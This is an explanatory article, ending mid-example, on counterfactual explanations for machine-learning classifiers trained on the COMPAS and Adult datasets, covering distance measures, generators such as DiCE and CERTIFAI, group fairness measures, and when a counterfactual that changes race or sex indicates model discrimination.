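# Counterfactual explanations on the COMPAS and Adult income datasets, and the bias they can carry

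## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what the two datasets contain

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's record that would have made a model decide the other way, such as "If your annual income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, the bank would have offered you a loan." The model is a program that has learned from past cases to sort people into classes, for instance those who will repay a loan and those who won't. The record is the program's input, a row of entries such as income, age and occupation. The loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gave the idea the mathematical form on which most later work builds.

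Researchers who develop counterfactual explanations mostly test them on public data, often the COMPAS and Adult datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and Adult contains American census records from 1994. Explanations computed on these datasets can give race, sex, age or marital status as the thing to change. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) includes an explanation that a defendant would have got bail if they had been Caucasian. Nobody can act on that, but it may be evidence that the model treats defendants differently by race. The strength of that evidence depends on how the explanation was generated and what data the model was trained on.

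### The definition and the formula

In Wachter and colleagues' full definition, a counterfactual explanation states that a model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the remaining variables had stayed constant. In life, a higher income may come with a new job, longer hours or a move to another city. The explanation leaves out these accompanying changes because it describes how the model responds to a different record. It can therefore be true without anyone knowing what causes what in the world.

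Many changed records would reverse a decision, and most are of no interest. Wachter and colleagues want the closest one, an idea they take from philosophers who analyse "if" sentences by way of the nearest possible world in which the "if" part holds. They find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i,x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's actual record and $x'$ is a candidate for the changed one. The model is $f_w$, where $w$ is the set of weights learned in training. The search holds these weights fixed and adjusts the record. The target $y'$ is the score the person wanted.

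The first term is the prediction loss, the squared gap between the score of the changed record and the target. The second term, $d$, measures how far the changed record lies from the original. The two terms conflict because the record closest to the original is the original itself, which gets the wrong score. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss. The search solves for $x'$ with some value of $\lambda$, then raises the value and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. With a complex model, the search can settle on a solution that is only locally best, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The next-best results can serve as alternative explanations.

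Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in their review *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, also write the problem more simply, as minimising $d(x,x')$ subject to $f(x')=y'$. Their example is Alice, whose mortgage application fails. An extra 10,000 or 50,000 dollars of income would get her the loan, but only the smaller change is worth telling her about.

A generator is an algorithm that searches for counterfactual explanations of a given model, and generators differ in how they search. DiCE, the generator by Mothilal and colleagues, replaces the squared loss, which keeps falling until the score reaches 1. Any score above 0.5 already reverses the decision, so pushing it further makes the suggested change larger than necessary. DiCE's loss drops to zero once the score clears the threshold by a fixed margin. DiCE also searches for several explanations at once and favors sets whose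 members differ from one another.

In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) instead translate both the model and the distance into logical formulas and use a solver to check whether any record with the opposite decision lies within a given distance. They repeatedly halve the interval that must contain the smallest distance. This lets them get as close to the minimum as they like and prove that no record closer than a certain distance has the opposite decision. The search from random starting points doesn't guarantee this, so the counterfactual it returns may not be the nearest one.

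### Validity, proximity and sparsity

A generator's counterfactuals are graded on validity, proximity and sparsity. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the changed record the other decision. Proximity is how close the changed record is to the original, and sparsity is how few entries differ between them. Fewer changes are considered better, on the reasoning that people find short explanations easier to understand.

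Mothilal and colleagues measure validity, proximity and sparsity. Validity is the share of the requested explanations that are distinct and reverse the decision. Proximity for numerical features is the negative of the average distance from the original input, so higher is better. Sparsity is one minus the fraction of features changed. In one example from the Adult data, their model places a 22-year-old single white woman in the lower income class. She has a high-school education and works 45 hours a week in a private-sector service job. One counterfactual gives her a doctorate, makes her self-employed and sets her age to 34. That changes three of her eight features, so its sparsity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625.

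Proximity and sparsity can conflict. Raising a person's income from 20,000 to 200,000 dollars changes only one feature, while small changes to income, hours and savings change three but may stay closer to the person's original values.

### Measuring distance between records

Everything so far depends on the distance $d$, but the mathematics doesn't determine which $d$ to use. Records of people mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation, and the numbers come in different units. With plain subtraction, a difference of thousands of dollars in one feature would outweigh a difference of several years in another.

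Karimi and colleagues divide each numerical difference by the range of the feature, meaning its highest value in the data minus its lowest, so that no single change can cost more than 1. Wachter and colleagues divide by the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\mathrm{median}_j\,\bigl|X_{j,k}-\mathrm{median}_l\,X_{l,k}\bigr|$$

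The MAD of a feature is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. If five people are aged 20, 30, 35, 40 and 70, the median age is 35, the distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 35, and the MAD is 5. If the oldest person were 90 instead of 70, the range would rise from 50 to 70 but the MAD would stay at 5, which is why Wachter and colleagues value it for data with outliers. Using the MAD also makes a given change count for less in features that vary a lot from person to person.

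Categories have no natural distance between them, so Karimi and colleagues and Mothilal and colleagues both assign a distance of 1 if the category changes and 0 if it does not. Mothilal and colleagues considered measures based on how common each category is, but decided against them because frequency does not reflect how hard a change is to make, since a new degree is hard to obtain however many people hold one. The 0-or-1 rule has the same flaw because it assigns the same distance to earning a doctorate as to moving from private employment to self-employment.

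The scale chosen for the numbers also determines how much a change in a number counts relative to a change in a category. For the five people above, a five-year increase in age counts as 5/50, or 0.1, when divided by the range, and as 5/5, or 1, when divided by the MAD. A change of marital status counts as 1 in both cases. If these values are simply added, a change of marital status counts as much as fifty years of age on the first scale and five years on the second.

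The counterfactual also depends on how the differences in each feature are combined into one distance. Adding up the absolute differences, known as the $L_1$ or Manhattan distance, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, while squaring the differences first tends to spread it over many. Karimi and colleagues let the user mix the number of features changed, the average change, and the largest single change.

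A small experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much the choice of distance affects the explanation. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, law school entrance exam score and race, then searched for the change that would bring each student to an average prediction. One white student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With the unscaled squared distance, the search produced a grade-point average of 8.4, which no student can have, and an exam score of 20.6. For the same student and network, the MAD-weighted distance left the grade-point average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

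The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search in this experiment treated categories as ordinary numbers and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept whichever result was closer to the original.

### Explaining a decision and advising on recourse

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a favourable decision later. Such a change is called recourse.

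*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explaining a decision from advising someone how to change it. In its example, a bank refuses a mortgage to a 28-year-old software engineer, who may want to know why and what she can do about it. The survey recasts her questions as "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" Answering the first requires only the model. Answering the second also requires knowledge of the world, because acting on one feature often changes others, and a change that looks small in the record may take years of effort. The distance between two profiles is the same in both directions, but the effort can differ, since saving 500 dollars is harder than spending it. Advice also assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when she applies again.

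An explanation of a decision is good if it is true of the model, but advice is good only if the person can carry it out. "You would have got bail if you had been white" can therefore be a good explanation, but not good advice. The literature has not always kept the two uses apart. The survey found that most methods published as recourse compute profiles, and several works take the recommended actions directly from the difference between the two records.

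European law has so far addressed the use of counterfactuals to explain decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 on an Austrian telephone operator that had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, as Agence Europe reported in *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. The court said it could be appropriate to tell such a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a definition of a counterfactual explanation, and it applies whether or not the customer could have changed the data.

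### The COMPAS data

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product from Northpointe, now called equivant, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing further crimes. In Broward County, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when the jail books them, and judges see the scores when they decide whether to release them before trial.

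The news organisation ProPublica investigated the tool in 2016 and published the records it had gathered. According to its methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. Researchers generally use the file of 7,214 defendants for whom ProPublica counted two years of follow-up, although *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica applied the two-year cutoff. The file has one row per defendant and 53 columns, according to *Predicting Crime*, a case study that replicates the analysis.

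The label that models learn to predict is whether a person reoffended within two years, as measured by new arrests. ProPublica counted offences that led to a jail booking and left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. By that measure, 3,251 of the 7,214 people, or 45 percent, reoffended. The favourable outcome is a prediction of no new arrest, which papers on explanations commonly treat as a decision to grant bail.

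Those papers explain models that the researchers trained themselves on the COMPAS data, not the commercial tool, whose formula the company keeps secret. Mothilal and colleagues, for example, used five of the available features (age, gender, race, number of prior offences, and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour) to train a logistic regression and a small neural network. Each predicted the label correctly for 67 percent of the people held back for testing. The commercial tool uses questionnaire answers and criminal history, and race is not among its inputs. When an explanation computed on the COMPAS data includes a change of race, the model it explains has race as an input because a researcher included it.

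### The Adult data

The Adult data are older and larger. Barry Becker extracted them from the 1994 census database, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository two years later. The repository's page, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 records with 14 features each. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked and had more than a minimal income.

The features cover age, education (once as a category and once as a number), type of employer, occupation, weekly hours, capital gains and losses, country of origin, race, sex, marital status and position in the household. The data also include a sampling weight, which reflects the survey's design more than the person. Some features overlap in ways that matter for bias. For example, a model that isn't given a person's sex can often infer it from the household feature, which takes values such as "husband" and "wife".

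The label indicates whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year, which is true for about 24 percent of the records. Researchers count a prediction above this threshold as the favourable outcome. They use the prediction as a stand-in for decisions such as lending, where a high expected income would help, but no institution made decisions about these people on that basis.

Mothilal and colleagues reduced the Adult dataset's 14 features to eight: weekly hours, education, occupation, type of employer, race, age, marital status and sex. Only age and weekly hours are numerical. In their version of the COMPAS data, only the number of prior offences is numerical. So on both datasets, most of the changes their generator can make are changes of category.

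### Two measures of fairness between groups

A counterfactual explanation concerns one person, but claims that a model is biased usually concern groups. Two measures of group fairness recur in work on these datasets, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out both in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The measures compare people who differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. $A$ denotes the group, $\hat{Y}=1$ a favourable decision, and $Y=1$ a good actual outcome, such as repaying a loan.

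Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in both groups: $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)$. Equal opportunity requires the same rate in both groups among people whose actual outcome is favourable: $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,\,Y=1)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,\,Y=1)$.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay it. A bank approves 48 people from the first group and 32 from the second, all of whom would repay. This satisfies equal opportunity, because 80 percent of those who would repay in each group get a loan, but it violates demographic parity, because the bank approves 48 percent of the first group and only 32 percent of the second. If the bank then approves 16 more people from the second group, eight who would repay and eight who would default, both approval rates are 48 percent. Equal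 opportunity now fails, because everyone in the second group who would repay gets a loan, compared with 80 percent in the first.

Hardt and colleagues prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity. They argue that demographic parity lets a bank pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. It also rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, they argue.

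By ProPublica's published counts, the commercial COMPAS tool fails both standards. If a low score counts as the favourable outcome, 41 percent of black defendants and 65 percent of white defendants received it. Among those with no new arrest within two years, the shares were 55 and 77 percent.

Anyone can compute such figures without seeing the model, since they require only each person's group, prediction and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call these measures oblivious and prove that they can give identical figures for two situations in which the prediction depends on the protected attribute in quite different ways. The measures leave out how the model's output changes when an entry in a particular record changes, and a counterfactual explanation draws on that information.

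## How a search for the smallest change arrives at race, sex or age

Mothilal and colleagues print a few of DiCE's explanations for both datasets. Their COMPAS example is a black woman over 45 with 10 prior offences and a felony charge, who the model predicts will reoffend. DiCE returned four altered versions of her record for which the model predicts she will not. One changes only her race, to Caucasian. Another removes all 10 priors and makes her male, and another removes the priors and makes her Hispanic. The only one that keeps her race and sex lowers her priors to 9 and reduces the charge to a misdemeanour.

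The example from the Adult data is the unmarried 22-year-old woman for whom DiCE generated a counterfactual with a doctorate and self-employment at 34. Another of her four counterfactuals keeps her 45-hour week and service job but makes her a married man of 65 with a master's degree. She is also married in the other two. In one she is 47, with a white-collar job and a 33-hour week, and in the other she is still 22, with a professional degree and a 57-hour week.

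Mothilal and colleagues attribute the marriages to correlation, since married people in the data have higher incomes. They say the change of race accurately shows the woman when she would have got bail, and raises questions about racial bias in the model. They expect that in practice an expert or the user would name features for DiCE to hold constant.

### One man, several generators

Different counterfactual generators can produce quite different explanations for the same person and model. In *CounteRGAN*, Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on the COMPAS data and ran several generators on a 24-year-old black man with three priors, charged with possessing cannabis with intent to sell. The network gave him a 0.36 probability of not reoffending, below the 0.5 needed for a favourable prediction.

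| Record | Age | Priors | Sex | Race | Probability of not reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 3 | male | black | 0.36 |
| Gradient descent | 24 | −6 | male | black | 0.99 |
| Prototype-guided search | 25 | 2 | male | black | 0.50 |
| Plain GAN | 47 | −1 | female | Caucasian | 0.87 |
| CounteRGAN | 30 | 1 | male | black | 0.71 |
| CounteRGAN, black-box version | 36 | 2 | male | Caucasian | 0.54 |

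Wachter and colleagues' gradient descent method adjusts the record in small steps, and in this run nothing stopped it from reducing the number of priors below zero. The prototype-guided search also pulls the record towards a typical record of the favourable class. It crossed the threshold by making the man one year older and removing one prior, so the prediction could change without changing his race or sex.

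The remaining generators are based on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one neural network produces artificial records while another learns to tell them from real ones. Training them against each other makes the artificial records more realistic. The plain GAN generates a complete new record for each person. CounteRGAN generates only the changes to add to the person's own record, and its training penalises large changes. Its black-box version needs the model's scores but not access to the model's internal workings.

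The plain GAN made by far the largest changes on the COMPAS data. When Nemirovsky and colleagues tried it on images of handwritten digits, it produced the same image for every digit they put in. If it behaves similarly on the COMPAS data, the 47-year-old white woman is more a generic example of someone with a low predicted risk than an adjusted version of this man.

For the black-box version, the mathematics shows why race can change. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that with ideal training, and leaving aside the penalty on large changes, the generator's records follow the distribution

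$$p(x)\ \propto\ C(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how common a record is in the data and $C(x)$ is the model's score for the favourable class. People with high scores are therefore more common among the generated records than in the data. Suppose that half the people in the data are black and half are white, with average scores of 0.5 and 0.6. The white share of the generated records is then 0.6/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 55 percent. The model need not use race at all for this to happen. The averages may differ only because one group has more priors, and the generated population will still be whiter than the real one.

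Nemirovsky and colleagues take the changes to race and sex as a sign that the model probably has unfair biases, but they note that the training sample may have been unbalanced by chance and the model may have learned a spurious pattern. They say that general conclusions require an analysis of the complete dataset.

### The price of changing race

Whether a counterfactual changes a defendant's race can depend on the distance measure. In an invented example, a model gives each defendant a risk score of 0.2 for every prior offence, adds 0.6 if the defendant is black, and flags anyone who scores above 2.0. A black defendant with 10 priors scores 2.6 and is flagged. Changing the defendant's race to white or cutting the priors to 7 would each lower the score to 2.0, and the defendant would no longer be flagged.

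Under the usual rule for categories, changing race adds 1 to the distance. How much removing three priors adds depends on how the generator scales them. One scale is the range of priors, which run from 0 to 38 in the COMPAS data that Mothilal and colleagues used. The other is the median absolute deviation, assumed here to be 1.

| Change | New score | Cost with priors divided by the range | Cost with priors divided by the MAD |
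|---|---|---|---|
| Race from black to white | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Priors from 10 to 7 | 2.0 | 3/38, or about 0.08 | 3 |

For the same model and defendant, the nearest counterfactual is "if you had had 7 priors" when the divisor is the range and "if you had been white" when it is the MAD. For this defendant, race is the smaller change whenever the divisor for priors is below 3.

The outcome also depends on how far the defendant's score is above the threshold. A black defendant with 11 priors scores 2.8, and changing race alone lowers the score to 2.2, which is still above the threshold. On the MAD scale, the nearest counterfactual then changes race and removes one prior, a distance of 2, because removing four priors would be a distance of 4. A white defendant with 11 priors scores 2.2 and would score higher if black, so a search for the smallest change never alters a white defendant's race. Counterfactuals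 for the same model therefore include race for some of the people it flags and not for others.

Dividing by the MAD is common practice, according to *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), but it is impossible when more than half of the people have the same value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero. Capital gains in the Adult data is one such feature. In *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count 41,432 people without capital gains among the 45,222 in their version of the data. Whoever writes the generator has to choose another divisor, which determines how much a change in capital gains counts relative to a change of sex or marital status.

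A generator can avoid adding numerical and categorical changes together, but this doesn't necessarily make race less likely to appear. *P$^2$CE* (2026) measures the average numerical change and the number of changed features separately. It searches for Pareto-optimal counterfactuals, meaning those that no other counterfactual matches on every measure and beats on at least one. For the invented defendant, changing race and cutting priors both alter one feature, but changing race involves no numerical change. Changing race therefore beats cutting priors on either scale, and the generator discards the advice to have fewer priors unless the user forbids changes of race.

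The choice of distance does not always matter this much. In the law school experiment by Wachter and colleagues, two of the five students shown were black. When the search restricted race to its two permitted values, the counterfactuals changed the race of both black students to white under all three distances tested, and never changed the race of the three white students. The distance affected how much the grades and exam scores changed. With the MAD-weighted distance, one of the black students would have got an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.0 and "white" as the race. This suggests that when a model gives enough weight to race, counterfactuals can change it under different distances.

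A generator's user can also choose how much a change in each categorical feature adds to the distance. *ElliCE* (2026) offers a distance with an optional weight for every categorical feature, although its own experiments use ordinary Euclidean distance. With a high enough weight on race, the invented defendant's explanation would mention only priors, even on the MAD scale, but the model would still add 0.6 for being black.

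Age poses a different problem. It is usually a number, and people can only get older, but one year younger is the same distance away as one year older. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this symmetry makes distances unsuitable for features like age. Developers use stopgaps, such as assigning an infinite distance to impossible changes. Without such a rule, a search will propose a lower age wherever that improves the score.

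### Asking for several different explanations

A generator that simply returned the several nearest explanations would often offer near-copies, such as 7 priors, 6 priors and 5 priors, which is why DiCE favours varied sets. For $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ of a record $x$, DiCE minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{loss}(c_i)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

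The first two terms are the prediction loss and the distance from the original record, each averaged over the set, and the last term rewards diversity. $K$ is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with a 1 wherever two are identical, and its determinant, $\det K$, grows as they move apart. For two counterfactuals the determinant is $1-1/(1+d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between them, so it is 0 when they are identical and 0.75 when $d$ is 1. Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1.

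On the range scale, a search for one explanation leaves the invented defendant's race unchanged. Now the defendant asks for two explanations. The comparison below ignores the prediction loss because none of the records in it is flagged.

- With 7 priors in one explanation and 6 in the other, the distance term is 0.046 and the diversity reward is 0.051, for a total of −0.005.
- With 7 priors in one and none in the other, the total is −0.20.
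- With 7 priors in one and a change of race in the other, the distance term rises to 0.270, but the reward is 0.769, for a total of −0.50.

The search selects the explanation with the lowest total, so the second explanation is "if you had been white". On this scale, even removing every prior moves the record only 10/38 of a unit, while changing a category moves it a full unit. Changing a category is therefore the quickest way to make two explanations different, and the reward for difference outweighs the extra distance from the original record.

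The categories that change depend on the features in the dataset. Mothilal and colleagues kept five features from the COMPAS data, and only the charge and the number of priors are not demographic. The charge has just two values, so a search for four distinct explanations soon uses both, and then only the number of priors can vary without changing a demographic feature. This shortage shows in the experiments on COMPAS, where none of the methods without a diversity reward could produce more than six counterfactuals for anyone, whereas DiCE still produced sets of up to ten.

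One of those methods was DiCE itself with the diversity term switched off, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of what the term does. On the Adult data, the methods without the term gave each person explanations that barely differed in their categorical features, while DiCE with the term varied more of those features. These averages over 500 people don't separate race or sex from occupation or education, so it's unclear how much of the added variety was demographic.

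Sets of more varied counterfactuals also tend to change more features per counterfactual, which gives each one more chances to change a demographic feature. Vo and colleagues generated 100 counterfactuals per person on the Adult data, using 13 features and two of the search strategies in the DiCE software. Random search changed about 1.4 features per counterfactual, and any two counterfactuals for the same person differed in about 9 percent of the features. Genetic search, which builds new candidates from the best earlier ones, changed about 7.6 features, and the counterfactuals differed in about 26 percent.

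In these experiments Vo and colleagues fixed race, sex, marital status and native country. One example they give from their own generator is a black woman between 18 and 30 who does craft or repair work. Her household feature is "not in family". It changes to "wife" in three of her five counterfactuals, and to "other relative" and "own child" in the other two. Her sex stays the same in all five because it was fixed, but the search changed another feature that carries information about sex and marriage.

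### Changes that may do nothing

A counterfactual may change an entry that did not contribute to the new decision. DiCE starts from records filled with random values, rather than from the person's own record, and adjusts them until they get the other prediction, stay close to the original and differ from one another. A random starting record may have a different race or sex from the original, and the search may stop before changing it back.

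Mothilal and colleagues partly clean up the results afterwards. Their procedure restores the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, as long as the prediction stays reversed, but it does not restore categorical features. One of the counterfactuals for the woman with 10 priors removes all her priors and also makes her male, so it is unclear whether the change of sex was needed. In the invented model, a black defendant with no priors scores 0.6, far below the threshold, so also changing the defendant's race to white would be unnecessary. Restoring the original race and running the model again would show this.

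Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, when they had language models turn DiCE's output into plain English. In their example from the Adult data, a divorced white man of 33 in a blue-collar job becomes married, gets a white-collar job and changes race to "Other". The prediction came from a decision tree, which sorted each person using at most four tests on their features, and race may not have been one of the features tested. One draft of the explanation overstated the role of race, and another guessed that race had no direct effect. The language model couldn't check, because it had the two records and a description of the dataset but not the tree. The final version named the job as the main reason for the higher income and marriage as a further one.

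### How often it happens

The printed samples show that generators produce changes of race, sex and age. They don't show how often this happens. That would require a count over many people, but Mothilal and colleagues print samples for only one person per dataset, and Nemirovsky and colleagues for only one man.

In *TABCF*, Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) counted changes by type of feature in the Adult data. They ran five generators on 1,000 people whom a neural network had placed in the lower income class. The data had four numerical features (age, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses) and eight categorical ones. On average, DiCE changed 78 percent of the numerical features but only 2 percent of the categorical ones, or about one categorical change in every six explanations. The four sample explanations that Mothilal and colleagues print from the Adult data contain nine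 categorical changes.

Panagiotou and colleagues attribute the shortage of category changes to how the software handles categories. It stores marital status, for example, as a row of entries with a 1 for the person's status and 0 for the others. A small step of the search might raise "married" from 0 to 0.1. DiCE penalises this because the entries no longer add up to 1, and the software then rounds the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. This cancels the step, so the next one starts from the same place. Mothilal and colleagues describe picking the largest entry only at the end of the search, whereas the software in this comparison did so after every step. The difference may explain why the same generator seems to change categories often in one paper and rarely in the other.

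A method that rarely changes categories can still change age often. The comparison included a version of the method of Wachter and colleagues that locks every category. It could never change anyone's race, sex or marital status, but it changed all four numerical features, including age, for nearly everyone. The generator that Panagiotou and colleagues built to remove the imbalance changed 54 percent of the numerical features and 33 percent of the categorical ones. Correcting a bias towards numerical features thus brings more categorical changes into the explanations, and these can include race and sex. These percentages don't give separate rates for race, sex or age, because they group race with occupation and age with weekly hours. Karimi and colleagues did count changes of age separately when they tested their own generator.

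## When a counterfactual shows that a model discriminates

A counterfactual explanation can support a charge of discrimination when the changed record differs from the person's own only in a protected attribute and the model gives the two records different decisions. This shows that the decision depended on that attribute. Changing only one entry is called a feature flip, and anyone who can run the model can do it. For the invented black defendant with 10 priors, the flip is enough to avoid being flagged.

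This conclusion is only about the model. Wachter and colleagues point out that a protected attribute's influence does not prove illegal discrimination, because its use may be justified.

They apply the argument to search results, claiming that if the counterfactuals found change someone's race, then that person's treatment depends on race. They make this claim only for the kinds of distance they use, under which a nearest counterfactual contains no unnecessary changes. Suppose a counterfactual changed both race and an exam score, and race made no difference to the new decision. Restoring the original race would give a record that still gets the new decision and is closer to the person's own, so that counterfactual was not the nearest.

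Sokol and Flach (2019) turned the idea into a test of individual decisions. Under this test, as Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) describe it in *PreCoF*, an unfavourable decision is unfair if at least one counterfactual explanation of it changes a protected attribute.

### CERTIFAI's test for an individual

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, ask instead whether the protected attribute makes a favourable decision easier to reach. Their generator scores each candidate $c$ for a person's record $x$ by its fitness, $1/d(x,c)$, so closer records are fitter. The test runs the search once with the protected attributes fixed and once with them free to change. The person can claim unfair treatment if

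$$\frac{1}{d(x,c_{\text{free}})}>\frac{1}{d(x,c_{\text{fixed}})}$$

On the MAD scale, the invented defendant needs three fewer priors if race is fixed, which gives a distance of 3 and a fitness of 1/3. If race can change, the distance and fitness are both 1, so the complaint of discrimination holds. On the range scale, having three fewer priors is the nearest change whether or not race is fixed, so the two fitness values are equal and the complaint fails. The model adds 0.6 for being black in either case. A model can therefore pass this test merely because changing race counts as a larger change than changing something else.

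A result that suggests discrimination also needs care, because the generator may miss the nearest record. It starts from random records that get the other decision and keeps the closest ones. It then changes some of their entries at random, swaps entries between records and repeats. In the 2020 version of *CERTIFAI*, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee finding the closest record. The run that was free to change race may therefore have found a closer record by chance. Putting the original race back into that record tests this. If the decision stays favourable, the run with race fixed missed a closer record, and race was not the reason for the difference.

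The paired searches in the law school experiment by Wachter and colleagues work much like CERTIFAI's test. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. Keeping their race the same would have required a larger overall change.

### Several changes at once

Many counterfactuals in the published samples change a protected attribute along with other features. For example, DiCE removes a woman's 10 priors and also changes her sex to male. The first premise then fails, and finding out which change mattered requires trying each one separately. In the invented model, a black defendant with 11 priors gets the counterfactual "white, with 10 priors".

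| Race | Priors | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 11 | 2.8 | flagged |
| black | 10 | 2.6 | flagged |
| white | 11 | 2.2 | flagged |
| white | 10 | 2.0 | not flagged |

Changing race alone or the prior offence alone does not remove the flag, but changing both does. Race therefore mattered here, but in combination with a prior offence.

Sokol and Flach's criterion would count this case as discrimination, but it would also count counterfactuals where an inexact search included a change of race that doesn't affect the decision. Goethals and colleagues avoid these false alarms by accepting only explanations that change nothing but the protected attribute, so their rule misses the defendant with 11 priors. They do allow several protected attributes to change together, because a model can treat women and black people acceptably as groups and still disadvantage black women. The explanation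 would then read "If you had not been a black woman, you would have received the loan", even though changing only race or only sex would not reverse the decision.

How far one successful flip generalises depends on the model. A linear model adds a fixed amount to the score for each feature, so a flip that helps one person moves everyone else's score by the same amount in the same direction. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022) trained a linear model to predict success in the bar exam from data that included protected features, then used counterfactuals to expose its biases. In a nonlinear model, being male may help at one level of education and hurt at another, so one person's flip is weak evidence about how the model treats anyone else.

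### Records that describe nobody

Changing one feature can produce a record that no person could have. In the Adult data, changing a married man's sex but not his household feature produces a female "husband". The model has learned nothing about such people, so its prediction may be an artifact of how it extrapolates from other records.

Impossible records can mislead readers, as the meaningless race values in the law school experiment show. With the unscaled squared distance, the search changed the race entry of all five students, including the three white ones, so a reader could conclude that being white also held students back. Wachter and colleagues removed that impression by allowing only the two real race values.

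Unrealistic records should also count as evidence, because they can show what a model responds to. Goethals and colleagues imagine a hiring dataset in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A generator that returns only plausible counterfactuals can't show that a woman would have got the job if she had been taller, because the data contain no tall women. Yet the model may have rejected her because of her height. An unrealistic record is, however, poor evidence of how the model would treat a real person of the other sex, who would differ in other ways too.

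### People close to the threshold

Even a counterfactual that changes only the protected attribute does not measure how much that attribute matters. Suppose the invented model added 0.01 for being black instead of 0.6. A black defendant with 10 priors would score 2.01, just above the threshold, and would get the same explanation as before, "if you had been white". But only black defendants with exactly 10 priors would get that explanation, whereas with 0.6 those with 8, 9 or 10 do.

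An effect as small as 0.01 could come from chance in the training sample, and a model trained on another sample might subtract 0.01 instead. Counting flips over many people helps separate chance from a pattern, particularly with a nonlinear model, where chance effects should favour one group in some records and the other group in others. In a linear model, all the flips go the same way whether or not the effect is due to chance, so the better check is to retrain on new samples and see whether the direction stays the same.

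Goethals and colleagues made such a count on the Adult data. Their model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case, and it had sex as an input. Among the people it placed in the lower income class, switching the sex input would have moved 13 women and one man to the higher class. If each of these 14 people had been equally likely to be a woman or a man, 13 or more would be women about once in 1,100 tries. The model also placed more men than women in the lower class, so there were more chances to find men whom the switch would have moved up.

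The count is therefore good evidence that this forest tends to disadvantage women because of their sex, though it covers only a small number of people. On a law school dataset, the same procedure found 45 students who would have been predicted to pass the bar if they had been white, and three for whom the reverse held.

### When the explanation leaves race and sex out

A counterfactual explanation that doesn't mention race doesn't show that the model ignores race. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. In their example, white students got explanations that mentioned only exam scores, even though the same network marked black students down.

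A generator usually returns one counterfactual out of many. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (Papantonis and Belle, 2022) presents a generator that lets the user restrict any feature and search again. Papantonis and Belle tried it on a random forest that predicts whether law students will pass the bar. The model predicted that a white man with an admission test score of 34 and a grade average of 3 would pass. In the first counterfactual, a test score below 19.25 changed the prediction to a fail, which did not suggest bias.

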